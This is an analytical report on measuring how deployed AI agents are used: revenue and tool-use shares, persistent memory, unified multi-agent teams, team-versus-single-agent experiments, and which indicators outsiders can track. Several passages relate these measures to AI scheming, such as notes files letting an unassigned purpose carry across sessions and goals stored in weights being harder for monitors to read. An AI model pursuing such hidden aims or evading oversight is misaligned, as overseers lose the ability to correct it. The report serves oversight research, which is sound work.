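The accounts do show that spending is very concentrated. About 11,900 of Anthropic's roughly 40 million customers supplied 74 percent of its revenue in the year to September, and the five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Companies on its Enterprise plan pay less than $75 a month on average for each employee who doesn't write code, according to Rijo. The concentration of spending fits the Codex data, in which a small group accounts for most of the use. One or two large customers could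 therefore noticeably shift the agent share of revenue on their own.

Income from one Anthropic service would be easier to interpret. For agents that it hosts on its own computers, Anthropic charges $0.08 for each hour that a session is active, on top of the tokens. This hourly fee doesn't change when tokens get cheaper. However, the fees would cover only one product, and the 30-hour billing migration would bring in just $2.40 in session fees.

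### What a product's label leaves out

All of these shares depend on a crude division of products into agents and everything else. In the week before June 11, 60.3 percent of turns in Codex, the "agentic" product, used at least one external tool, so about two-fifths used none. In ChatGPT, the "conversational" product, 21.9 percent of turns used at least one.

ChatGPT may well account for most tool use because so many more people use it. At these percentages, Codex would need to handle about 27 percent of all turns across the two products to match ChatGPT's number of tool-using turns. Fewer than 1 percent of individuals used Codex, so its share was probably much lower. Johnston and colleagues warn that tool use is an imperfect sign of an agent, since a chat may include a quick web search and some agents need few tools. Still, counting tool-using turns would probably place most agent-like activity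 in ChatGPT, rather than all of it in Codex as a count by product would.

Agents' share of use and revenue also doesn't show how long or connected their work is. Most Claude Code turns last under a minute, yet all of Claude Code's revenue counts as agent revenue. A company whose engineers ask an agent for hundreds of small fixes a day may spend more than a company that gives an agent a whole migration each month.

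Splitting traffic between agents and people is also difficult because a fixed pipeline is neither. The pipeline in the billing example sends 300 prompts that no person types, so a rule that counts all automated traffic as agentic would include them. Under that rule, a company that replaced its chats with bounded, separately checked model calls would appear to have moved toward agents.

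## Do deployed agents keep lasting memory and act as one system?

Agents' share of use and revenue doesn't show whether their work continues from one session to the next. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run. They produced 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions for $20,000, an average of about 50 lines and $10 per session. A usage log would show about 2,000 small jobs, although all of them served one long-term goal and nobody actively intervened along the way.

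A system of deployed agents can be unified across time, across parts, or both. It is unified across time if later sessions continue the goal and plan of earlier ones, which rules out an agent that starts each session from nothing. It is unified across parts if agents that work side by side follow a single plan that one of them holds and can revise. Two assistants that remember everything about their separate users but never work together don't meet this second condition.

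### What each kind of memory carries forward

An agent's memory has to be stored either in text that software feeds back to the model or in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

When a session becomes too long for the model to read at once, products such as Codex replace the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. A good summary keeps the goal, the plan and the reasons for past choices. If the billing agent's summary records that amounts are in whole cents but omits that the agent itself chose this, the agent may mistake the choice for a requirement when the tax calculation fails. Compaction lengthens one session, and it counts as persistent memory only if the summary also reaches a later session.

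Project files hold instructions that an agent rereads at the start of each session, such as which tests to run before it changes the billing program. People usually write these files, which mostly contain facts and standing rules but can also include a plan. Wroblewski (2026), in *Crazy Agent Scale*, reports advice from Clement Pang, who built an open-source system for running many agents. Pang keeps the specification for a job outside the agents' context, where they can read, search and edit it as they work.

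Some products collect facts about a person from past chats, such as their job and preferred programming language, and store them in a user profile. The profile makes answers more personal but rarely includes unfinished work, so a chatbot could keep profiles of a billion users without doing any long-horizon work.

Notes that an agent writes for its later self are much more likely to contain a plan. The billing agent might record that it has converted forty tables, doubts its choice of whole cents, and intends to redo the tax queries next. *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) follows the AI Village, an experiment in which 27 agents have memory files, their own computers and a group chat. The agents run for eight hours a day and work on each goal for one to three weeks, so they have to resume their work after many interruptions.

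Developers can also change a model's weights, for example by training it on records of a company's past migrations. The new knowledge and habits then reach every session that uses the model. A power-seeking goal of the kind Carlsmith worries about would spread the same way. But weights are poorly suited to storing a plan that changes every hour, because each revision would need more training.

Whether an agent's memory holds facts or plans matters for scheming. A profile that records a preference for short answers does little to help a model scheme, but a notes file could let a purpose that arose in one session guide the next, even a purpose nobody assigned. However, it is far easier for a person or a monitoring system to read the notes than to read a goal out of the weights.

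### Can a plan outlive its session?

An agent's job might continue even if a fresh copy replaces the agent every few hours and has only the files to work from. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) tested something close to this with Codex in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*. An agent had to rebuild three hard programs by studying a working copy of each: a file difference viewer, a tool that compresses web style sheets, and a compiler.

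After one agent had worked on a program for 8 to 12 hours, Lyu and colleagues continued from its code in two ways. They either resumed the old session and relied on compaction, or cleared the conversation every three hours so that each new session began with only the code, notes and manual. They ran each version with GPT-5.6 Sol and with the newer GPT-6.1 Sol.

The fresh sessions were ahead over the first hour in all six comparisons. In five of the six, the fresh and resumed sessions finished close together. The exception was the file viewer with GPT-6.1 Sol, where the resumed session spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the only open item in its notes, and six hours later still passed the same tests as before. The fresh sessions read the same kind of notes, then checked a wider range of features and gained 10 to 20 tests within half an hour.

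In that case the goal carried over after the conversation was lost, but the old plan did not, and losing the plan helped. So a system can retain a goal without retaining its plan for reaching it. A log of session lengths would not show this continuity, because no session in the chain lasted more than three hours.

The agents kept working partly because the test software prompted them to continue whenever they stopped, and showed them how much time remained. Total working time overstates how unified an agent is if the agent keeps going only because a script restarts it.

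In Pang's system, a long-running agent can "retire" before its conversation needs compaction. A new agent starts and receives more than a set of files, because the two exchange what they know before the old one shuts down. This breaks the rule that one continuing process must hold the goal, plan and memory, but the rule seems too strict here. A better test for a series of sessions is whether each successor takes up the same goal and the current plan without a person restating them. A retirement of this kind would pass, but a new session would fail if an engineer wrote out its next step.

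### Offered, switched on or used

A memory adoption figure can mean four different things. Suppose a company offers memory to 1,000 people and turns it on by default for 800 of them. Later, 150 of those 800 switch it off and 50 of the other 200 switch it on, so 700 people have it on. Last month, saved memory changed what the agent did for 90 of them. Depending on the measure, adoption is 100, 80, 70 or 9 percent.

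A company's help pages can show whether it offers memory and what the default setting is. Finding out how many people have it on takes usage logs or a survey, though people may not remember their settings. How often memory changes an agent's work is the hardest to measure. An agent can load a saved profile without using it, so counting memory retrievals isn't enough. Measuring the effect requires running the same requests with and without the saved memory and comparing the work, much as Lyu and colleagues did with old conversations.

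In the most detailed study of Codex, Johnston and colleagues don't report how many users have memory switched on or how often saved memory affects later work. Even if a company had memory on by default for most users, that would be weak evidence of a shift toward unified agents, because most of the saved memory could be facts about users.

Johnston and colleagues measure the use of skills, which are files of reusable instructions for a particular kind of task, sometimes with software attached. In the week to June 11, 2026, 26.6 percent of active Codex users used at least one skill, up from 5.4 percent on March 1. The share was 25.7 percent for personal accounts, 30.4 percent for organisations outside OpenAI and 96.2 percent for OpenAI staff.

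These figures count use rather than availability, so they are more informative than a default setting, but they cover different things. Some skills, such as image generation, come installed with Codex and preserve nothing from a user's earlier work. Teams can also write their own skills, for example to produce a monthly report in the house style. Johnston and colleagues found that growth came especially from these custom skills and from plugins, which bundle skills with connections to other software.

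Even a custom skill preserves a procedure, not an unfinished plan. If the billing company wrote a skill for testing tax calculations, each of the pipeline's 300 calls could load it, and the pipeline would be no more unified than before. The increase in skills shows that people are building agents into repeated work. Better evidence of unity across time would be how often an agent reads an earlier session's notes and continues the work they describe.

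### Five tests for a system with many parts

For agents that work side by side, five questions are more useful than a count of the agents: who holds the overall goal, who can change the plan, what memory the agents share, whether an agent continues after finishing its job, and who combines the results.

These tests are hard to apply to a recent experiment at Anthropic. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that took 28.7 hours to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic made one agent the lead and the other 999 helpers. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, but they all shared a Git repository, which stores successive versions of files, and a database where they claimed tasks, exchanged notes and recorded finished work.

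| Test | Billing pipeline | Lead agent with 40 helpers | Fermat team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the overall goal? | Engineers and their script | The lead | The lead, though the whole team had the list of statements to prove |
| Who can change the plan? | Engineers | The lead, after an engineer approves the first version | The lead, within milestones that Anthropic's staff chose |
| What memory do the parts share? | Only what the script passes on | What the lead includes in each helper's instructions | The repository and the database |
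| Does a part continue after its job? | No | No | A helper can claim another task |
| Who combines the results? | The script and engineers | The lead | Agents submit proofs to one shared version, which a program checks |

The first two tests matter most for the debate about scheming, because a part that holds the goal and can revise the plan has the most room to pursue an aim of its own. The Fermat team is largely unified by those tests, as is the billing system with a lead. In some ways the Fermat team is more unified, because its members could read and add to a common record, while each billing helper sees only its own piece. Drexler's safeguards, which limit what each component knows and reset it afterwards, would therefore restrict the billing helpers much more than the Fermat team's members.

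People still made many of the decisions. Anthropic's staff asked the team to prove the theorem and 59 milestones leading to it. They also supplied definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 smaller results that an earlier team had proved. The lead had to divide up the work between those milestones, which is a narrower job than finding a route to the theorem. The surrounding software also sent the lead 19 reminders of the remaining time, each encouraging it to continue.

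According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the earlier team of agents worked for 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines of Lean. A researcher directed the team, and a specialised platform, Prove2Me, linked each statement to the smaller ones it depended on and showed which were ready to work on. Before the researchers adopted Prove2Me, their attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The earlier team therefore relied on a person and a purpose-built program for part of the plan, while the later run used an AI lead and an ordinary database.

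Martin reports that the second team used a third as many output tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. Those reductions don't measure the benefit of the new structure, because the second team also had a newer model and a head start from the first team's results. The run does show that a very large team can finish a long, connected job with no researcher steering it.

Agents designed to work as one system can fail to do so in practice. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Kimi Code, Moonshot's programming agent, had 40 minutes to rebuild a tool for handling genetic sequences. The main agent wrote the common code and then assigned 22 commands to 20 helpers. It assumed a two-hour limit and waited for the whole batch to return. When time ran out, only two helpers had reported back, and the main agent had not started the joining and testing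 it had planned. The program passed 92 of 440 tests.

Li and colleagues read 1,062 runs with helpers and found coordination failures in 650. The most common group, a third of all the failures they recorded, involved shared files, for example when one agent overwrote another's finished work. In a few runs, the main agent left an essential part unassigned. In one Kimi Code run, it assigned five helpers to pieces of a software library but left out the core module, and the result passed no tests.

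Products also differ on the other tests. Lyu and colleagues explain that a Codex helper keeps its own conversation and can receive more work after it reports back. In the design used in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), the lead decides how many workers to start, and nobody can exchange messages with a worker while it runs. By contrast, Osmani (2026) reports in *Claude Code Swarms* that Claude Code gained "agent teams" in February 2026, in which teammates coordinate as they work.

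Claude Code can also be hard to classify as either a lead agent or a pipeline. In the version Li and colleagues tested, the main agent writes a script that starts helpers in stages, specifies which stages depend on which, and collects the results. While the script runs, it looks just like a fixed pipeline, but the main agent wrote it for this one job and can write another if the job changes. An observer who finds fixed code connecting the parts should therefore check who wrote it and who may rewrite it.

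A lead agent can emerge even when nobody appoints one. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) put 50 agents of equal rank into Minecraft for three hours and told them to build a thriving civilisation. The agents had a directory of names, a shared workspace and private messages. Ada, the agent at the top of the directory, soon became the leader. Other agents asked it for approval, and it wrote a plan for the settlement that they could all read.

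### When one person runs several agents

Johnston and colleagues also measured how many Codex agents each person ran at once in the week before June 11, 2026. They found that 67.4 percent of users at organisations outside OpenAI and 63.9 percent of users with personal accounts never ran more than one at a time. Most of the remaining users never ran more than two. At OpenAI, only 10.7 percent of staff never ran more than one at a time, and 28.6 percent ran five or more at once at some point.

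Each figure is based on the largest number of agents a person ran simultaneously at any point in the week. Two agents count as simultaneous if their turns, in separate conversation threads, overlap for more than 30 seconds. Someone who ran five agents together for one minute on Monday therefore counts the same as someone who ran five together all week.

A peak of five agents could reflect very different arrangements. An engineer might have five agents fix five unrelated faults, which are short, separate tasks. The engineer might instead divide the billing migration among the five agents and combine the results themselves. That is long-horizon work in a modular system, because the engineer keeps track of the overall goal. If one agent maintained a plan that the other four followed, the five would form a unified system. Or one agent might handle the whole migration while the others did small,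 unrelated tasks.

Johnston and colleagues describe OpenAI's heaviest users as people who delegate, monitor, review and coordinate several streams of work. If this is accurate, the person often does what a lead agent would do, and some of the most intensive use of agents is modular at the level of the whole project, even if each agent handles a large task.

Concurrency can also fall as systems become more unified. If the engineer stops running five agents and gives the migration to one lead agent that starts its own helpers, the peak drops from five to one in logs that count only the threads people open. The helpers may also never run at the same time. In about a quarter of the Codex runs that Li and colleagues studied, the main agent created helpers but never had two active at once.

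### Do teams do better than single agents?

Ngo doubted that many complex tasks divide cleanly, and experiments can now test this. Most of them compare a single agent with a team of agents led by an AI. Both count as unified under the tests above, so a better result for the team would not be evidence for a pipeline with people between the stages. But the experiments show what is lost when several agents share a task, which affects how companies are likely to build their systems.

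*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison. It tested nine models on six sets of tasks, using a single agent and four kinds of team, for a total of 260 combinations. The agents in a team either worked independently, had a lead, debated as equals, or combined a lead with debate. Every arrangement had the same tools and a matched budget. The table compares the best and worst teams with a single agent on five of the six sets.

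| Work | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | +9% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing faults in software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

These are relative changes. In financial analysis, the average score rose from 34.9 percent for a single agent to 63.1 percent for a team with a lead. The team could search different sources at once, while the single agent went through them one at a time and didn't look far enough. Planning in Minecraft, by contrast, involved sequential steps. To make one kind of wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and then used much of its budget on messages.

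The planning tasks are closer to long-horizon work than the financial ones because their steps depend on each other. This suggests that teams are weakest on long-horizon work, but the planning tasks are very short. They can't show what happens in a job that has dependent steps and is also too large for one agent to manage comfortably.

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula to predict when teams help. In it, the benefit of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236*s*, where *s* is the single agent's score in standard deviations from the average. The benefit reaches zero at *s* = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45 percent. Above that point, extra agents should lower performance, because the single agent leaves less room for improvement while the coordination overhead stays the same.

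This threshold is a rough guide at best. The full formula explained only about 37 percent of the variation in results on held-out data. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, note that the term behind the threshold is not statistically significant after a stricter correction.

Yang and Shi then tested the 45 percent rule on customer service, with about 7,950 simulated conversations for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. One agent planned and talked to the customer, a second used the database and a third advised on company policy. This team scored 28 points lower than a single agent on average, and 13 and 22 points lower in the two settings where the rule predicted that it would win. Without a limit on its budget, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

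Part of that loss came from the team's poor design. The planning agent never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and when the database agent was ordered to change records, it failed to follow the order exactly about three-quarters of the time. Yang and Shi planned to fix this and repeat the experiment but did not run the full repeat. Still, the fault is an example of a problem that splitting work between agents can cause, since a single agent would have had both the plan and the tool descriptions.

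A theoretical argument supports the same conclusion. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares single agents and teams with equal reasoning budgets. According to *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), Tran and Kiela start from a theorem of information theory that processing a message can't add information about its source. A helper's summary can lose some of what the helper knew but can't add to it, so an agent with the full record should do at least as well as a team.

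That argument assumes that an agent reasons equally well however much text it has to read. If a long record makes mistakes more likely, splitting the work into short, separate pieces can be more reliable. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* cites a system that completed a million-step task without error by splitting it into single-step subtasks. An agent that got each step right 99.9999 percent of the time and couldn't correct mistakes would complete the whole task only about 37 percent of the time. A highly modular system has a large advantage on tasks that divide this neatly.

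Programming falls between these extremes, because large programs contain many separable modules that must eventually fit together. Li and colleagues gave Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code 354 programming tasks, with and without helpers. The benefit of helpers grew with program size. Across four sets of long tasks, helpers lowered the average test pass rate of the three products by 8.3 percentage points on the set with the smallest programs and raised it by 4.3 points on the set with the largest.

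Claude Code did worse with helper agents on short repair tasks, solving 59 of 100 compared with 83 alone, but better on the longest tasks, solving six of 28 compared with two alone. Helpers raised average token use to between 1.4 and 3.3 times the single-agent level, depending on the product, and runs usually took longer even though the agents worked in parallel.

Lyu and colleagues found smaller gains when they compared scores at equal cost. On randomly chosen programs, helpers raised the share of tests passed by about 1 to 5 points but multiplied the cost by 2.6 to 3.8. For the same money, a single agent did as well or better. Helpers seemed more valuable on hard programs, where they added 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol. But a single agent gained 6.7 of those points when it was instructed to examine the original program thoroughly before starting, which raised its cost by about half. Much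 of the helpers' advantage evidently came from checking more, which one agent can also do.

That advantage may shrink as models improve, but the evidence is mixed. On 16 hard programs, the average gain from helpers fell from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol, whose single agent worked for longer before it stopped. If this decline continued, companies would have less reason to pay for teams. But on the ten hard programs in the random sample, the median gain rose from 2.0 to 8.4 points over the same three models. Both trends are uncertain because two runs of the same system on the same program differed by about 7 points on average.

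Other results also suggest that some of the gains people attribute to teamwork come from extra computing. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) examined a system that assigns its agents expert roles. Its accuracy was 53.4 percent with experts chosen for the task and 54.4 percent when every agent had the same generic role. In machine-learning engineering, *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that none of the teams tested did significantly better than one strong agent. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven programming agents, advises developers to use a single agent until they can identify a phase of broad exploration that clearly benefits from parallel work.

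Searching for security flaws is one such case. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of the study, reports that the coordinated agents found 266 flaws using about 27 million output tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the coordinated group's finds were in parts of the code that the separate agents weren't told to search. Within the same areas, both groups used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Coordination helped mainly because the group could decide where to look.

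Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), the source of that account, found that agents cooperate well when one can use another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result. They have more trouble with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no obvious place in a hierarchy. Encounters with such peers will become more common as more people have their own agents, and a large group of interacting agents won't necessarily be a unified system.

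*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of simulated users who each had a separate agent, where the agents had to share something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four settings, these groups did worse than groups served by a single agent. Appointing a lead agent and stating clear priorities improved the results when the agents shared a budget. Companies whose employees' agents often conflict may therefore have a practical reason to put one agent in charge, even if they started with many separate ones.

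## Which of these measures can an outsider track?

Most figures on how people use agents come from company logs. An outsider, meaning someone without those logs or privileged access to a developer, can look up some measures every quarter and compare the results. Others are available only when a company chooses to publish them, and a few are not available to outsiders at all. The table sorts the measures into these three classes, and its grades are rough judgments.

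| Class | Measure | Source | Frequency | Independence | Coverage | Stability of definition | Ease of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Benchmark time horizon | METR | A few times a year | High | Mostly public models and software tasks | Low: new tasks twice in 2026 | Low to medium: developers can train on similar tasks |
| Open | Agents' share of OpenRouter tokens | OpenRouter | Continuous | Medium | A small, developer-heavy part of the market | Medium | Medium: one large account can move it |
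| Open | Agent-labelled commits | Public code on GitHub | Any time | High | Public projects only | Medium: labels change with products | High: anyone can leave off a label |
| Open | Memory, helper and approval settings | Product documentation | Any time | Low | Products on public sale | Medium | Medium: companies choose what to document |
| Open | Revenue by type of payment | Securities filings | Quarterly for listed US companies | Medium | Companies that file | Fairly high | Low for totals, higher for categories |
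| Published by choice | Turn duration, approvals, interruptions | Anthropic | Irregular | Low | Mainly one product | Low | High: the company picks dates and percentiles |
| Published by choice | Token shares, task size, parallel agents | OpenAI | Irregular | Low | OpenAI's own products | Unknown: few repeats so far | High, for the same reason |
| Hidden | Longest unbroken run across products | Nobody has full records | Never | None | None | No agreed definition | Outsiders could not tell |
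| Hidden | Internal use at AI companies | Company records | Occasional glimpses | Low | One company at a time | Low | High |
| Hidden | Human review after the model's output | Customers' records | Never | None | None | No agreed definition | Outsiders could not tell |

Outsiders can track what models can do, how common agents are and what products allow. No public source regularly reports how long agents run or how often people check them, which matter more to the debate about scheming. The logs that Baumann and colleagues collected from volunteers are a partial exception. Other researchers could extend that work without a company's permission, but only with programmers willing to share their sessions.

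### What developers can't see in their own logs

Because Anthropic can't reliably link separate API requests into sessions, its February study examined single tool calls rather than whole jobs. If the billing company built its own migration agent on the API, Anthropic would receive up to 2,400 separate requests and couldn't reliably tell that they were part of one job.

Matching the requests by their text would probably work for a simple agent, since an agent usually resends its history with each call. It would fail when a summary replaces the history, when a lead agent starts a helper with fresh instructions, or when a new session begins from a notes file. The largest unified systems do all of these things, so text matching would tend to miss the cases that matter most.

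Studying single calls also gives more weight to jobs that make many calls. Suppose one company runs a migration of 2,400 tool calls and 240 other companies each run a job of ten calls. About half of a random sample of calls would come from the migration, although it is only one of 241 jobs. Anthropic warned that, for this reason, its sample overrepresents work with many sequential calls. It also left out groups of similar actions that came from too few calls or customers, so a month-long agent doing something unusual at a single company would not appear.

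Anthropic also cannot see whether a customer's staff review the results later, and some of the actions in its data may not be real. It could not determine whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place, and it believed that many apparent data thefts were security tests.

Anthropic can follow a job from start to finish in Claude Code, because it runs the product. It can presumably do the same for the agents it hosts, since it charges for each hour a session is active. But if a customer uses Claude to plan a project and another company's model to carry it out, neither developer has the full record. The customer has it, but only for its own agents.

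### How publication can create a trend

Suppose a company measures its longest turns for six quarters and gets 44, 38, 46, 37, 48 and 36 minutes. If it publishes only new records, readers see 44, 46 and 48 and conclude that turns are getting longer, even though the average fell from about 43 minutes in the first three quarters to 40 in the last three. This can happen without dishonesty, because researchers naturally write up results that look interesting.

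The choice of dates has a similar effect. Anthropic's February study covered both the rise in its longest turns and the decline after mid-January. If Anthropic had published in the first week of January, outsiders would have seen only the rise.

Vague wording can hide a change as well as exaggerate one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of an August report by Anthropic on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In the public version, Anthropic said the speedup was "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement fits that number but would fit 1.2 equally well, so an outsider could not have used it to track the speedup.

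Companies also choose which units to report. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but said this almost certainly overstated the real productivity gain. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the figures were unaudited and came out days after Anthropic filed to go public. A company about to sell shares has a reason to show that AI is taking over more work, while one facing new regulation might prefer to emphasise human control.

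An outsider can partly guard against this by recording the definition, dates and sample for each number, and by noting when a company stops publishing a figure. A missing figure is weak evidence by itself, but there is reason for suspicion if the company stopped publishing it just after it started to fall.

### Counting agents in public code

Outsiders can search GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. *Agentic Much?* (2026) searched it for traces of coding agents, including configuration files written for an agent and telltale features of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. The researchers also searched projects without configuration files to find "silent adopters". To compare agents with human programmers, they excluded commits (saved changes) by ordinary bots, such as programs that publish new releases.

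*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates that 15 to 19 percent of GitHub projects showed traces of agents by mid-October 2025. Use ranged from a handful of commits in some projects to most commits in others. Simple searches on GitHub's website turned up millions of commits and pull requests by the most popular tools. Anyone can repeat those searches, but the results include some false matches and can count the same project several times.

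A follow-up in June, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), found adoption more than twice as high. It also calculated a commit ratio, the AI-assisted share of all commits from people and agents. This ratio had risen too, despite strong signs that the count missed some agent activity.

But the June study sampled newer projects, and teams starting projects in 2026 choose their tools afresh, while teams behind older projects may keep their habits. Anthropic stated in its June study that the share of GitHub projects with agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. If that figure comes from comparing the two samples, some of the growth is due to the change of sample. An outsider could separate growth in adoption from the effect of changing the sample by checking the same list of projects each quarter and also drawing a fresh sample each time.

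The sampling tool covers only projects that at least ten users have starred, and outsiders can't search private code, where most companies keep their billing software. The count also depends on agents adding their names to commits. If a popular agent stopped doing this, measured adoption would fall even if nobody had changed how they worked.

Commits give little information about the length or structure of the work. The billing agent could save its two days of work as one commit or a hundred, and the pipeline's engineers could label their commits the same way. So although the commit ratio is a good independent measure of how common agents are in public programming, it is a poor measure of how unified they are.

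### Scoring autonomy from an agent's code

An outsider can learn more about a system's structure from its code if that includes the orchestration code, the ordinary software that connects models, tools and people. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) proposed scoring this code without running the agent, and tested the idea on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agent systems.

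The taxonomy covers an agent's impact and its oversight. Impact is what the agent can do and where. Oversight is how the developer has arranged the agents' interactions, when a person takes part, and what records the system keeps. Specific settings in the code determine which of three levels each of these five attributes gets. For example, under AutoGen's setting for human input, an agent set to "always" asks a person after every step, one set to "terminate" asks only about whether to stop, and one set to "never" does not ask.

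Three researchers scored each application. The last column of the table gives their agreement as Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy | Applications at the highest level | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 8 of 10 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing | Open access to the internet and the host computer | 7 of 10 | 0.60 |
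| Orchestration | Developer fixes the sequence | No set limit on interactions | 3 of 10 | 0.67 |
| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 7 of 10 | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0 of 10 | 0.47 |

Overall agreement was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial. The raters agreed most on orchestration and human involvement, the attributes most relevant to unified agents. The billing pipeline would score lowest on orchestration because its programmers fixed the order of the calls, while a lead agent that could keep creating helpers without limit would score highest.

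The taxonomy doesn't cover how broad a goal the agent pursues. Cihon and colleagues left this out because it depends partly on the model and on how people use the system. A high score can't show which component, if any, holds the whole goal. An agent could score high because it can run any code, consults nobody and has no limit on its interactions, even if its only task is to repair a single broken query.

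The human-input setting can mislead too. One agent may talk to the user while it runs many others that never do, so a search of the code would find a person in the loop even though most of the work happens without one. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that seeks approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click. The answer depends on which actions need approval, which a three-level score can't capture.

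Someone who reads only a product's code will miss any structure the agent creates while running. In the version of Claude Code that Li and colleagues tested, for example, the main agent wrote its own script for coordinating helpers. Reading the code also doesn't show how many people use an application or how long the jobs they give it take.

Still, the method is cheap, and it could be useful for tracking change because most of the ten applications kept AutoGen's default settings for oversight. If a popular framework stopped requesting human input by default, many applications would probably do the same, and an outsider could find the date of the change in the framework's public history. Cihon and colleagues suggest using AI to score all open-source AutoGen applications, which would also make the sample large enough to show a trend.

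### What the AI Agent Index adds

The code for most commercial agents isn't public. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent agents and found 23 of them fully closed. It recorded 45 kinds of information about each agent as of December 31, 2025, including its memory, its architecture and when it needs approval. This information came from public documents, product demos and correspondence with developers.

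The index rates autonomy from 1 to 5 by the user's role. At level 1 the user directs the work and makes the decisions, and at level 5 the user only observes. Chat assistants mostly ranged from 1 to 3. The five agents that operate a web browser reached 4 or 5, and two of them gave users little or no way to steer a task once it had started. Business platforms were at level 1 or 2 while someone designed an agent, but the finished agent often ran at 3 to 5. On six of these platforms, an event such as a new email could trigger an agent to run without human involvement.

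A high rating doesn't imply long-horizon work, since an agent that files each incoming email without asking anyone would rate a 5. The researchers also rated the most capable version of each agent that a customer could readily set up, rather than the versions customers actually set up.

Public information that matters for oversight was often missing. The researchers found none for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact. Twelve of the 30 agents offered no monitoring of use, or only a notice when users reached a limit, so some customers may not have good records of their own agents' work. Four agents ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them. When the researchers asked developers to check the entries, only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

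The index uses "none found" when nobody could find public information about a feature, and "none" when the feature is definitely absent. Anyone who uses the index to track change needs to keep that distinction, because if the next edition lists lasting memory for more agents, some companies may have added it, while others may have only documented memory their agents already had.

The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), is a poor baseline because Staufer and colleagues substantially changed the criteria for inclusion in the second. A smaller share of developers replied the second time. Staufer and colleagues attribute the drop to the first edition's broader criteria, which had let in academic groups that usually answered, so it may not mean that the industry had become more secretive.

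The second edition describes products from almost a year ago, and it excludes agents that work in only one field and agents that companies use internally. An outsider could apply its questions to a short, fixed list of products every quarter, which would produce comparable readings with far less work than a new edition.

### What privileged access showed at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, is the best recent example of an outside group looking at internal records. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They studied data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. The team concluded that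 Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including intermediate measures of progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers could therefore see where evidence was missing, which they usually can't learn from a company's own report.

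METR's access let it learn when each unreleased model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, which it could not have learned by watching product launches. Brinsa argues that this date shows how far internal use can run ahead of the public record. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that with public models alone, one could conclude that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate, but that adding the internal models rules this out.

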